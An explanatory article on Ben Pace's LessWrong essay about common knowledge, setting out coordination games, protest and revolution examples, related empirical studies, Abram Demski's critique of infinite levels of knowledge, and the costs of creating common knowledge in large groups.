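# Ben Pace's essay "The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge"

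## What the essay explains: common knowledge and coordination problems

"The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge" is an essay about common knowledge, a concept from philosophy and game theory. Ben Pace, who helps run LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and decision-making, posted it there on 15 March 2018. A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Pace claims that a group stuck in an arrangement nobody likes needs common knowledge to move together to a better one, and that creating common knowledge among many people takes a lot of resources.

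The concept was old by 2018. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces it to David Hume in 1740 and credits the philosopher David Lewis with the first full analysis, in 1969. Pace did not claim the idea was new. He wrote the essay because someone had pointed out to him that no good post explained how common knowledge works in society, and he wanted one he could link to. Raymond Arnold, another of the people behind the forum, suggested that he write it because the term ought to be standard vocabulary there. Pace wanted to explain the idea concretely rather than in mathematical or logical terms, so he worked through everyday cases and kept the mathematics to a few small tables. He cautioned that the definitions should all be correct, but that the examples in the second half are more speculative and probably contain some mistakes. A reader brought up *Common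 Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), a talk that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given at a summer programme for high-school students. Pace replied that the talk had got him thinking about the mathematics of the subject, on which he had drafted follow-up posts, and that he would add it to the essay's further reading.

Pace opens with three puzzles that share an answer: why dictators censor the press, why people on dates talk so indirectly about what they want, and why religious rituals repeat words that everyone present already knows.

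### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Mutual knowledge is the weaker notion, in which everyone knows a fact but may not know whether the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, and each thinks she alone has heard. When one student says it aloud, they all learn that the others know too, and the fact becomes common knowledge. LessWrong's index page on the subject, *Common Knowledge*, draws the same contrast and adds that true common knowledge is "rather hard" to establish.

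Pace takes his main illustration from Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001). Two co-workers, here named Anne and Bob (Chwe uses "you" and "I"), ride home on a packed bus, one standing near the front door and one near the back. A mutual acquaintance on the pavement shouts to them both to come for a drink. Each would enjoy the drink but mainly wants the other's company. When the doors open, the crowd keeps them from speaking, so each has to decide alone whether to get off.

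If Bob is asleep, he doesn't hear the shout and stays on the bus. If both hear it but Anne can't see Bob, the shout is mutual knowledge, but she stays on because, for all she knows, he is asleep. Now suppose Anne sees Bob raise his head at the shout and look around, but can't tell whether he has seen her. She knows that he heard it. But if he hasn't seen her, he doesn't know whether *she* heard, and may well stay on. Anne can work this out, so she still stays on. One more level of knowledge wouldn't settle it either. If Bob did see her react but doubts that she noticed him seeing her, he too has a reason to stay on, because she may not know that he knows she heard.

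Chwe calls this knowledge about other people's knowledge "metaknowledge", and he concludes that every level of it matters, since a doubt at any level can work its way back down to the decision. What ends the regress is eye contact. Anne and Bob look at each other as the acquaintance shouts, glance at her, and nod. Neither of them counts levels. They have taken part in a public event, one that each observes while seeing the other observe it, and all the levels arrive together. (The nod matters as well as the glance. Without it, they would share the knowledge that she shouted, but not the knowledge that they both mean to get off.)

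Many readers will know the distinction from Hans Christian Andersen's "The Emperor's New Clothes", in which everyone in a crowd sees that the emperor is naked, but no one says so until a child does. The child tells the crowd nothing new about the emperor, but turns what each person knew privately into common knowledge. The tale is a standard illustration in this literature, used by the psychologist Steven Pinker among others, though Pace does not include it.

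### Two games that look alike

Pace compares two games to show what common knowledge is good for. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Anne's payoff comes first in each cell, and higher numbers are better.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Anne: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Anne: D** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer mutual cooperation (top left) to mutual defection (bottom right). But if Bob cooperates, Anne gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating, and if Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Bob's payoffs are the same. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Pace's examples include arms races and doping in tennis. With a whole population, the game becomes the free-rider problem. Everyone is better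 off if everyone pays taxes, but each person is better off still if everyone else pays and they don't.

In the second game, Pace changes both payoffs to 0 in the two cells where the players' choices don't match. The 3s and 1s below are illustrative. His argument depends only on both players preferring (C,C) to (D,D), and (D,D) to a mismatch.

| Pace's coordination game | Bob: C | Bob: D |
|---|---|---|
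| **Anne: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Anne: D** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

On the bus, C means getting off and D means staying on. The game has two equilibria, (C,C) and the worse one, (D,D). Neither player gains by betraying the other, so there is a problem only when both are already playing D. Anne can't do better by switching to C alone, since her payoff would fall from 1 to 0, and Bob can't either.

Pace concludes from this that prisoner's dilemmas need new incentives, such as fines for tax evasion or disgrace for athletes who dope. Incentives can also solve coordination problems, but better information may be enough. Expected payoffs support his conclusion. Let p be the probability Anne assigns to Bob choosing C. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating brings her 3p on average and defecting brings 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 whatever she believes about Bob, so learning his plans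 would not change her choice. In the coordination game, C brings 3p and D brings 1 − p, so C is better when p exceeds 1/4. Her choice therefore depends on her beliefs about Bob, which a nod from across the bus can change.

People often call this second game a stag hunt, though the name is not Pace's and his table does not quite fit it. The story goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined men hunting a deer together, each liable to desert his post if a hare ran past. In the modern version, given in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hunter who goes after hare gets the same modest payoff whatever the others do, while a hunter who goes after stag gets more if joined and nothing if alone. In Pace's table, both players get 0 when their choices differ, including the one who made the safe choice.

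With the illustrative numbers, the three games differ only in x, your payoff for staying at D while the other player moves to C. If the other player moves with probability p, your expected payoff is 3p for moving and xp + (1 − p) for staying. For x below 3, moving is better when p is greater than 1/(4 − x).

| Payoff for staying put while the other moves (x) | Game | Moving pays if the other moves with probability above |
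|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pace's coordination game | 1/4 |
| 1 | Stag hunt | 1/3 |
| 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | no probability is high enough |

The gap between 1/4 and 1/3 widens with other payoffs. Skyrms uses 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare, so a hunter should go for stag only if more than 3/4 sure that the other will too. If both mismatch payoffs are 0, as in Pace's table, the threshold falls to 3/7. With those zeros, the threshold is below one half whenever mutual C beats mutual D, so a player who treats the other's choice as a coin toss should switch to C. In a stag hunt, a player that unsure may do better to keep hunting hare. Pace's version therefore makes bad equilibria look easier to leave than many of them are.

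Repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another. If the players can either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect from then on, the repeated game is a stag hunt, because mutual conditional cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Repetition gives the players an incentive to cooperate, but each still has to predict what the other will do.

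### The dictator's problem

Pace's first puzzle is political. Many people under a dictatorship want a revolution, and together they are stronger than the police, but rebelling makes sense only if enough others rebel. If only a few rebel, they die without achieving anything. Such outcomes are the corner cells of the table, and the people want to move from one equilibrium to the other without passing through them.

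Suppose 1,000 people in a town want the dictator gone, and 300 in the street would be enough to overwhelm the police. For each person, living under the regime is worth 1, marching in a failed revolt is worth 0, and marching in a successful one is worth 3. A person does better to stay home if nobody else marches, and to march if everyone else does, provided that staying home during a successful revolt is worth less than 3. So nobody marching and everybody marching are both equilibria, as in the bus example.

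Now suppose all 1,000 townspeople learn from private conversations that the whole town hates the regime. This is mutual knowledge, and the town can still stay quiet for years. Each person may know that the others aren't loyalists but suspect that they don't know this about one another, and so expect them to stay home and stay home too. A newspaper that everyone reads could change this, and so could a crowd in a square, where people see that others are ready to act and that everyone else sees it too. According to Pace, this is why dictators go after the press and why their fall so often begins with a riot.

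The weak point is the proviso in brackets. If the revolution succeeds, a person who stayed at home gets the same free country as the marchers without having faced tear gas. If that is worth 4 to her, x is above 3 and the problem has become one of free-riding. Everybody marching is then no longer an equilibrium, but exactly 300 people marching is, because each of the 300 is indispensable and nobody else is needed. News that 500 of her neighbours are going would now be a reason for her to stay at home. Theorists who treat protest as a coordination problem have to suppose that marchers gain something the others don't, such as standing under the new regime or pride in having been there.

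Economists call protest a game of strategic complements if expecting more people to come makes you keener to come, and a game of strategic substitutes if it makes you less keen. Pace's example works only if protest is a game of complements. In *Protests as Strategic Games* (2019), Cantoni, Yang and colleagues studied protest in Hong Kong to find out which it was.

The researchers worked with 1,234 students at one university before the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016. A week ahead, they asked the students whether they planned to march, and paid them for good guesses about how many others would. About 17 per cent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers gave that figure to a random two-thirds of the students, and two weeks after it they asked all the students whether they had gone. Among students who had guessed too low, the figure raised their forecast of turnout among their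 fellow students by about 4.5 percentage points and lowered their own turnout by 2.1 points. Among those who had guessed too high, the forecast fell by 9.5 points and their own turnout rose by 6.4. In both groups, turnout changed in the opposite direction from what Pace's example implies. Overall, each extra point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by roughly half a point.

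Only 37 of the students, or 3 per cent, marched, so these effects rest on few people. Among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who received the figure marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who did not. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who received it marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who did not, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. Attendance was also self-reported. However, the obvious biases would tend to produce the opposite effects. A student who took the figure as a hint from the researchers, or as a sign that the cause was good, should have become more willing to march on hearing that many were going.

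Cantoni and colleagues suggest that three things explain the result, though they can't prove it. First, a march that reaches a certain size achieves its aim whether or not one more person comes. Second, the students thought a crackdown was more likely at a larger march. Third, attending a small march shows your friends more about your convictions.

This finding counts against Pace's assumption, for which he gives no evidence, that protests in general are coordination problems in which people are only waiting to hear that others will come. It counts much less against his account of revolutions in the dictator example. The Hong Kong march was an annual event that the authorities largely tolerated, part of a long campaign, and no one expected it to bring down a government that day. Cantoni and colleagues expect that a large expected turnout will encourage people to join one-shot uprisings that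 will either topple a regime or be crushed. They expect the same where any protest brings a crackdown, because larger crowds offer protection. They did not measure either effect, but their reasoning closely fits Pace's case.

The experiment also did not manipulate common knowledge. Each student read the figure privately in an online survey, and the message did not tell her that others had read it too. The figure changed her estimate of turnout without creating the shared certainty that came from the nod on the bus.

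Other work supports the view that the answer depends on the protest. Hager and colleagues shifted activists' beliefs about turnout before two right-wing rallies in Germany. Expecting a higher turnout made the right-wing activists less willing to attend and the left-wing counter-protesters more willing, though the study measured intentions, not attendance. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024) models what happens to turnout when people's information becomes more alike, as it might when they all follow the same news. A later paper, *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), concludes that more similar information helps people act together when regime change is hard to achieve, but hinders them when it is easy, because it also makes free-riding easier. Similar information falls short of common knowledge, but the result suggests that a free press would be most dangerous to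 the strongest regimes, which fits Pace's explanation of censorship fairly well.

The nearest thing to a direct test is *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior* (Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told about 5,200 women in rural Kyrgyzstan either that 1 in 10 people in the country wanted women to be more active in politics or that 7 in 10 did. Both figures were real expert estimates. They also told some of the women, chosen at random, that other members of the community were receiving the information too. They call this "mutual knowledge", but in the terms used here it is the next level up, knowing that others know. The figure alone changed what the women believed about their neighbours' opinions but had no effect on whether they went to community meetings. Among women who were told that others had been informed too, the gap in attendance between the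 "7 in 10" and "1 in 10" groups was 3 percentage points wider, a result on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.098).

The study measured attendance at a community meeting, not an uprising, and it added only one level of knowledge, whereas common knowledge requires all of them. Still, the result fits the pattern Pace would predict, since the same fact had no effect when people held it privately but mattered when they thought others knew it too. The direction of the effect fits his argument less well. Nearly all of it came from women who heard that support was low and then stayed away (attendance fell by 3.6 points, p = 0.006). Good news did not significantly increase attendance, even when others shared it. The researchers' best explanation is fear of disapproval, which is stronger when the neighbours know that the disapproval is widespread. So a ruler with few opponents has a reason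 to publish that fact and to make sure people know that others have seen it.

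## Whether people need common knowledge to coordinate

Pace writes that "we need common knowledge" for everyone to switch to the better choice at the same time. He defines common knowledge as having endless levels. Taken literally, the claim is very strong, because it implies that if Anne and Bob fall short at the fortieth level, they don't have common knowledge and should stay on the bus.

One of Pace's own examples doesn't fit the claim. His second puzzle is why people on dates talk so indirectly. An explicit rejection lowers a person's status, so each person drops hints they could later deny, such as an invitation upstairs to listen to records. Pace describes such couples as trying to reach (C,C) *without* common knowledge, until both are very confident that the other is interested. At that point, each makes a move because the other will probably welcome it, and common knowledge comes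 afterwards, if at all. They put off common knowledge because, if one asks outright and the other says no, neither can pretend it didn't happen.

Pace later added a note saying he had oversimplified the flirting example. Either person may not have decided yet what they want, and deniability lets them back out without snubbing the other. Someone who bluntly names the flirting can end it, because the other must then say no or admit to flirting. This makes flirting less like the bus example, where both passengers want the drink and lack only information about each other. People who are flirting may also not know their own payoffs.

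### Doubts about the endless levels

A reader of the essay objected that real people may never have all the levels. Suppose "knows" means "thinks more likely than not". Reaching level n includes reaching every level below it, so the probability that two people have got that far can only fall as n rises. The probability of common knowledge is whatever this sequence falls towards, and nothing guarantees that it is above zero. Small losses don't help by themselves. To take an invented case, suppose that each level k, from the second up, removes 1/k of the probability that remains. The thousandth level removes only a tenth of one per cent, but by then just one thousandth of the original probability is left. (If each level removed 1/k² instead, the total would never fall below one half.)

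The usual defence is that nobody has to reason through the levels one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following David Lewis, treats them as a chain of implications that follow from a public event. This did not reassure Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents. In "Contra Common Knowledge", posted on LessWrong in January 2023, he argues that common knowledge requires everyone to be certain that they have it, so even the slightest doubt on Anne's part would rule it out. In his view, real people are never completely certain of such things, so common knowledge never occurs.

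The premise that common knowledge requires complete certainty is easier to dispute than the premise that people lack such certainty. In the ordinary sense, Anne can know which bus she is on without being willing to stake her life on it. The philosopher Giorgio Sbardolini (2024), in *Who's afraid of common knowledge?*, cites a similar reply from Richmond Thomason, who holds that common knowledge, like ordinary knowledge, depends on the context and the risks, and can survive far-fetched doubts. However, anyone who accepts that common knowledge allows small doubts has to explain why those doubts don't add up over endless levels of people knowing what others know.

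Demski adds a timing problem from computer science. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that arrives either at once or a second later. She can't be sure he has it until a second has passed. Bob can't tell whether it was slow, so he has to wait a second after reading it before he can be sure that she is sure. Each further level takes another second, so they can't reach all the levels in any finite time. In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) propose a new definition under which people can reach common knowledge at different times. This wouldn't answer Demski's argument from certainty, which doesn't depend on timing.

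### Two generals and one message

People coordinate, which would be impossible if coordination required common knowledge and common knowledge never occurred. Demski therefore goes on to argue against the claim that coordination requires it.

The standard argument for that claim is the two generals problem. Two armies are camped on opposite sides of an enemy that would lose to a joint attack but defeat either army alone. The generals, Alice and Bob, can communicate only through messengers, who may not get through. Alice sends word that she will attack at noon. Bob receives it, but she doesn't know that he has, so he sends a confirmation. He then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. No finite number of messages produces common knowledge, so, on the standard account, neither general attacks.

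In Demski's solution, Alice sends her message and then attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that a joint attack is worth 10 to each general, attacking alone is worth −50, and staying in camp is worth 0. One message in 100 is lost. Bob attacks if he gets the message and otherwise stays in camp, because he doesn't know when to attack. Alice's expected payoff from attacking is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, compared with 0 for staying in camp. Bob, if he gets the message, expects 10 from joining her and 0 from not joining. Neither gains by changing plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Alice would do better to stay in camp only if a lone attack were more than 99 times as bad as a joint attack is good.

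Demski considers the objection that the generals need common knowledge of which equilibrium they are in. He replies that Alice has told Bob which one, and has no reason to lie. Even if Bob doubts her a little, attacking is still his best choice. A reader points out that in computer science, where the problem comes from, a solution has to work every time, and that by this standard the problem is impossible to solve. Demski accepts this. But people deciding whether to act together can usually accept some risk of failure.

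If the message arrives, Alice and Bob have p-common knowledge, which replaces "knows" at every level with "believes with probability at least p". The economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet studied it systematically in 1989. Here, Bob is sure of the plan, Alice is 99 per cent sure that he has received it, Bob is sure that she is 99 per cent sure, and so on. The probability never drops below 99 per cent, because the doubt at every level is about whether this one message got through.

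This answers the reader's objection for cases of this kind. Confidence stays at or above p at every level if some event, whenever it happens, leaves everyone at least p sure that it has happened. Eye contact on a bus plausibly comes close to being such an event, but whether it does is an empirical question about people.

### Dinner and the check marks

The e-mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, is harder to answer. In Demski's version, Alice and Bob want to eat wherever their favourite chef, Carol, is cooking that night. Carol moves unpredictably between two restaurants, and only Alice hears which one she is at. Alice and Bob each get 0 for staying home, +1 for meeting at Carol's restaurant, and −2 for going out without meeting there. Alice messages Bob to say where to meet. When he reads the message, their app automatically sends her a check mark. When she sees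 the check mark, the app sends him one, and so on. Each message or check mark has a small chance ε of getting lost, so the exchange eventually ends.

If Bob gets no message, he stays home, since guessing the restaurant would bring him at most ½ × 1 − ½ × 2 = −½. Now suppose Alice has sent her message and sees no check mark. Either the message never arrived, which had probability ε, or it arrived and the check mark didn't, which had probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that Bob never got her message is therefore

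ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is always more than one half. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022), in *Supplement to Common Knowledge*, use the same fraction in their proof for the standard version. With ε at 1 per cent, it is 0.5025. Going out would bring Alice at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so she stays home.

Next, suppose Bob has the message but no check mark. By the same calculation, Alice probably never saw her check mark, in which case she is at home, so he should stay home too. The same reasoning then applies to Alice with one check mark, then to Bob with one, and so on for every finite number. Two people with 50 check marks each should therefore stay home, just as they would if nobody had sent anything.

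The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that coordination needs full common knowledge, and that even a very large number of levels of mutual knowledge can be no better than none. Demski disagrees. He points out that people arrange dinner by phone all the time, and argues that they would not do better if they understood game theory and stayed home. If a theory of rationality implies that they should not meet because their app displays check marks, he thinks something is wrong with the theory.

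The expected payoffs show how the theory goes wrong. With ε at 1 per cent, they are:

| Rule | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes once she has sent the message, Bob once he has it | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| Alice waits for a check mark, Bob goes once he has the message | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Each waits for a check mark | 0.951 | 0.970 |
| Both always stay home | 0 | 0 |

Alice gains 0.01 by waiting for a check mark, which makes Bob lose 0.03. Bob then gains 0.01 by waiting for one himself, which makes Alice lose about 0.03. Both are now worse off than at the start, but each still gains by asking for a little more reassurance than the other.

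To follow this reasoning to the end, Alice must expect Bob to follow it too, and to expect the same of her. So the argument depends on common knowledge of rationality, which Demski has just argued nobody has. If Alice suspects that Bob will simply turn up, she should go. They may therefore get to dinner because they lack common knowledge. Demski admits that this solution is fragile, because it works less well the better they know each other.

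Demski also gives a simpler case. Two players each name an amount from $0 to $100. Both receive the lower amount, and whoever named it gets a $10 bonus unless they tie. Each wants to name slightly less than the other, so the standard theory predicts that both name $0. Demski expects real people to do much better, because each can only guess how low the other will go.

### Replies to Demski

Demski suggests, though he isn't sure, that p-common knowledge might replace common knowledge altogether. This works for the generals but not for the diners. For each diner, going out is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other will be there. If the system had no check marks, Alice would be 99 per cent sure that Bob had her message. With check marks, seeing none tells her that something may have gone wrong, and her confidence falls to just below one half. The same doubt arises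 at each higher level, so after any finite number of check marks, the diners do not have p-common knowledge for any p above one half. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Monderer and Samet showed that the players can coordinate if the system sends no replies, so the extra information is what prevents coordination.

One reader suggested that people would stop counting after, say, five check marks, think of the number as "five or more", and go out. This is an equilibrium. If Alice is in the "five or more" group, Bob is in it too unless one particular check mark got lost, so her expected payoff is again about 0.97. Someone with only four check marks still does best to stay home. Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar result in 2001 by assuming that sending or reading messages lowers a player's payoff, so players don't send or read long strings of them. Demski would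 like a general theory of when it is rational to lump cases together, since any particular cut-off looks arbitrary. Another reader noted that each player must also expect the other to lump cases together, which again raises the question of what they know about each other.

One reader replied that plain commitment avoids the counting. The reader had been in group chats where everyone would go to the bar if the others did, so nobody ever settled it. If Alice announces that she is going to the second restaurant, and goes whatever her phone shows, Bob can ignore the check marks. Her commitment has to be real, though, because if Bob thinks she might stay home when no check mark arrives, the counting starts again.

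Another suggestion treats common knowledge as a matter of degree, so that an announcement increases the "commonness" of a fact without making it perfectly common. Demski agrees that this is closer to what happens, but points out that it contradicts the textbook theory, in which common knowledge is all or nothing. He worries that if experienced people use the term loosely, newcomers who take it literally will think coordination is much harder than it is.

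### Coordination without the levels

Demski suspects that people coordinate mostly by learning from experience how others behave. In *Uncommon Knowledge* (2017), the philosopher Harvey Lederman had already developed a similar view, along with an argument against common knowledge that doesn't equate knowledge with certainty. He argues that people have only inexact knowledge of how things look to each other. He doesn't object to the infinite number of beliefs that common knowledge involves, since he knows, for every n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns.

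He imagines two perfectly rational contestants, Roman and Columba, on a game show. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a 100 cm mast, then replace it with one with a 300 cm mast. If the second mast is taller than the first and both press a button, each wins $1,000. Anyone who presses alone pays $100. The second mast is obviously taller, but people misjudge heights, by about 3 per cent in his example. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm to Columba. And if it did, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm to him. After 37 such steps the figure is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 cm. So at the thirty-eighth level, they don't know that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

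The argument works only if the contestants share precise information about how people misjudge heights, and Lederman concedes that real people rarely do. He therefore doesn't claim to have proved that nobody ever has common knowledge. Daniel Immerman replied in 2021 that people can often rule out the intermediate steps. For example, the argument would not work if the contestants knew that someone had stolen every mast between 100 and 300 cm.

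Lederman's own explanation of how people coordinate doesn't depend on the sailboat argument. Roman should press because he expects Columba to press, and he expects that because people usually do their part when everyone can see what is best for everyone. For example, people step aside for each other on the pavement, and someone handing you soup doesn't let go until you have hold of it. Four levels of knowledge would be enough to support Roman's expectation, but Lederman doubts that people usually count even that many. He thinks they respond instead to things they can observe, such as someone looking at an object, then at you, then back at the object.

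Lederman's account fits the bus example well. Anne has seen people nod and then do what they agreed to, so she gets off. It fits the example of the dictator's town less well, because few people have seen enough uprisings to know how their neighbours behave in one. Lederman offers his account as one possibility among several, and says that choosing between them would take a lot of empirical work.

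He is also sceptical of p-common knowledge. The main results in its favour assume that the players are commonly *certain* of other things, such as the payoffs and each other's rationality, and he thinks common certainty is as doubtful as common knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the broader theory, but it barely affects the generals' solution, because Alice doesn't need to be certain of any of this as long as she thinks it likely enough that Bob will attack.

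Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people don't have common knowledge, but he wants to keep the theories that use it. He rejects other philosophers' comparison of common knowledge to a frictionless plane, a simplification that gives nearly the right answer. As friction gets smaller, a real surface behaves more like the ideal one, but he argues that in the e-mail game, more check marks bring the players no closer to meeting. He prefers a comparison with boiling water, which physicists model as if it had infinitely many molecules. On his view, common knowledge belongs to ideally rational people who differ from us in kind, and models of them show how coordination is possible but don't predict what we will do. Lewis, for example, used something like common knowledge to show how a language could rest on convention, even though people would seem to need a language to agree on a convention.

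This defence doesn't help Pace, because he was explaining how real people get off buses and overthrow dictators. His explanation requires common knowledge, or something close to it, to play a part in what they do.

### How people perceive common knowledge

In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested whether people infer the levels from a public event. In their first study, they recruited 69 people online and excluded 9 who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read three short stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one, both see a car crash while standing together in their garden. In other versions, Sally hears privately that Edward saw it, or each learns privately that the other knows.

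The participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. When the event was public, their certainty that he believed it had happened averaged 87.7. For beliefs about beliefs, the average fell only slightly as levels were added, from 76.2 at two levels to 74.1 at four and 72.5 at six. The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 levels, which nobody could follow, and asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it however many more levels they added. When the event was public, 63.3 per cent said yes, compared with 23.3 per cent when only one character knew that the other knew.

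The second study used cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee in a library. The researchers recruited 59 people and excluded 2. This time 89.5 per cent accepted the 18-level belief when the guards could see each other, compared with 17.5 per cent when each saw the spill without knowing that the other had. The participants also made mistakes. When the guards' knowledge was private, they still gave average ratings of 30 to 36 to beliefs that the guards had no grounds for. (Two of the researchers made the same kind of mistake in designing the study, and the third caught it.)

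These studies were small, and participants answered questions about fictional characters without having to coordinate with anyone. The results support Pace's view that a public event lets people take the levels for granted without counting them, but they don't show that people *need* the levels. De Freitas and colleagues assume that need from the start, and they say in a footnote that they use "common knowledge" to include p-common knowledge. They also describe earlier experiments in which people chose to hunt stag more often after a public smoke signal than after a series of one-way messages. As they point out, this doesn't prove that people were reasoning about each other's minds. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together by the light of the full moon without any reasoning.

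### Pace's account without the endless levels

Pace's contrast between the two games still holds. It depends on whether confidence in the other player can change your choice, and you can have that confidence without endless levels of "I know that you know."

His account of the bus needs more correction. Chwe concluded that a doubt at any level can keep Anne in her seat. But a doubt should keep her there only if it lowers her estimate of the chance that Bob will get off below a threshold set by the payoffs. Suppose she has seen Bob look round but can't tell whether he has seen her, and thinks there is a 1 in 2 chance that he will get off. She should get off under the illustrative payoffs given earlier for Pace's game, which require only a 1 in 4 chance, but stay on under Skyrms's stag hunt payoffs, which require 3 in 4.

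The difference between private and public knowledge still matters too, though a finite number of levels can account for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Chwe in which four people will each revolt only if at least three of them do. If they stand in a square and each knows only the views of the two people next to them, everyone knows that three people are willing, but nobody revolts. None of them can rule out that the person opposite is a loyalist. If that person were, the two people in between would each know of only two willing rebels, counting themselves, and would stay home. If three of the four all know one another's views, those three revolt. Coordination in the square already fails at the second level, because people don't know what their neighbours know. The result of the experiment in Kyrgyzstan also depended on a single extra level.

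To coordinate, people need enough confidence that the others will act, but they don't need common knowledge. A public event is a good way to give many people that confidence at once, though experience, a reliable message or a firm commitment can sometimes provide it too. On this reading, the dating example is no longer an exception, since each hint makes the couple a little more confident and neither has to say anything outright.

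## Why common knowledge is costly to create among many people

To create common knowledge among many people, someone has to arrange a public event, and the crowd has to pay attention to it. Anne and Bob, on the bus, needed only a glance and a nod. Pace argues that common knowledge is far more costly to create among hundreds or thousands of people (one reader called this the essay's key insight), and that people who overlook this cost misjudge why societies stay stuck. He gives no measure of the cost, and his examples involve several different costs, which don't all grow with the group in the same way.

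### What people spend

Pace's third puzzle concerns religious ritual, in which members of a congregation give up half of every Sunday to repeat ideas they already know. Repeating them together creates common knowledge of what the community rewards and punishes. Once everyone has said the words aloud, nobody who breaks a rule can claim not to have known it. This makes rule-breakers easier to punish, so fewer people break the rules. Pace thinks communities have gradually adapted their rituals to this purpose. The words are simple and repetitive, so everyone can be sure everyone else knows them, and people often sit in a circle, where they can see one another watching.

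If members of a hypothetical congregation of 200 each give three hours a week, they give 31,200 hours a year in total, as much as 15 people working 40 hours every week. A congregation of 2,000 would give no more time per person. The example shows that keeping norms common knowledge takes regular effort, but not that the effort per person rises with group size.

Start-ups are better evidence for that. The founders of a small company can put a lot of time into each of the first 20 hires, so the whole team shares a detailed picture of the product. Pace says this doesn't work with 100 employees. A large company can keep only a few sentences in common, such as its name, its mission and a handful of values, and even those take work. Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, advises founders to choose four to eight values, attach a story to each, and tell every story every day. One reader worked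 at a company while it grew from about 60 to about 130 people. Informal communication broke down before managers replaced it with anything formal, and the staff who saw the problem couldn't fix it without support from senior management.

Pace doesn't explain why size has this effect, but one reason may be the number of conversations required. If a shared understanding depends on everyone talking one-on-one with everyone else, 20 people need 190 conversations, or 19 each, and 100 people need 4,950, or 99 each. A speech to the whole company avoids this, but can convey only as much as one speaker has time to say.

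With textbooks, most of the expense comes at the start. In the early days of quantum mechanics, Pace writes, a newcomer had to read the right journal articles in the right order, and physicists at a conference often had to explain the basics before they could get to a new idea. Then some of them wrote textbooks, universities taught the next generation from them, and physicists could use the jargon without explaining it. Going without common knowledge has a cost too. Even when 90 per cent of the people around him know an idea, Pace often explains it to everyone, because he isn't confident that they all do. (Strictly, a speaker needs only to know that the listeners understand the jargon, which falls well short of common knowledge.)

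Pace's last example is the news. Whole countries used to tune in to the same programmes, and people read and discussed the *New York Times* although most of it had no direct effect on their lives. In return for their attention, they got a set of events that they could all refer to. Chwe, in *Rational Ritual*, cites a 1998 estimate that the comedy *Seinfeld* drew only a third of the audience share that hit programmes had drawn in the 1960s. Pace thinks nothing has replaced these shared sources, since Facebook shows each user a different selection. Even a small forum has this trouble. Demski points out in *Contra Common Knowledge* that many LessWrong readers miss the posts that its editors promote. The loss of shared news removes a channel that made it easy to turn each new announcement into common knowledge.

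Creating common knowledge can also burden people who never wanted it. After a fire or a terrorist attack, Facebook lets nearby users tell all their friends that they are safe. Friends can then see who hasn't responded, which puts pressure on everyone nearby to respond, even those who were never in danger. Pace considers this a waste of time and attention.

### Groups of 150

Pace says that human intuitions about coordination developed in tribes of 150 people or fewer, citing "Dunbar's number". Among other primates, species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. The psychologist Robin Dunbar arrived at the figure by extending this trend to humans.

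Researchers still disagree about the result. In *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021) repeated the calculation with larger datasets and several methods. Their estimates of average human group size ranged from 16 to 109, with 95 per cent confidence intervals as wide as 4 to 520, and they concluded that naming any one number was "futile". In *Dunbar's number*, Dunbar replied that they had used flawed statistics and ignored evidence from sources such as telephone records. In *Why we dispute Dunbar's number*, published in The Conversation, the critics answered that his preferred method gives 289.8. Dunbar (2025) still defends a figure of about 150 in *Why friendship and loneliness affect our health*, citing an average of 154 across observed groups such as villages, businesses and personal networks. Later that year, in *Removing the glass ceilings*, Papadopoulos,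 Andrews and Michlich (2025) disputed his wider account of what limits the size of mammal groups.

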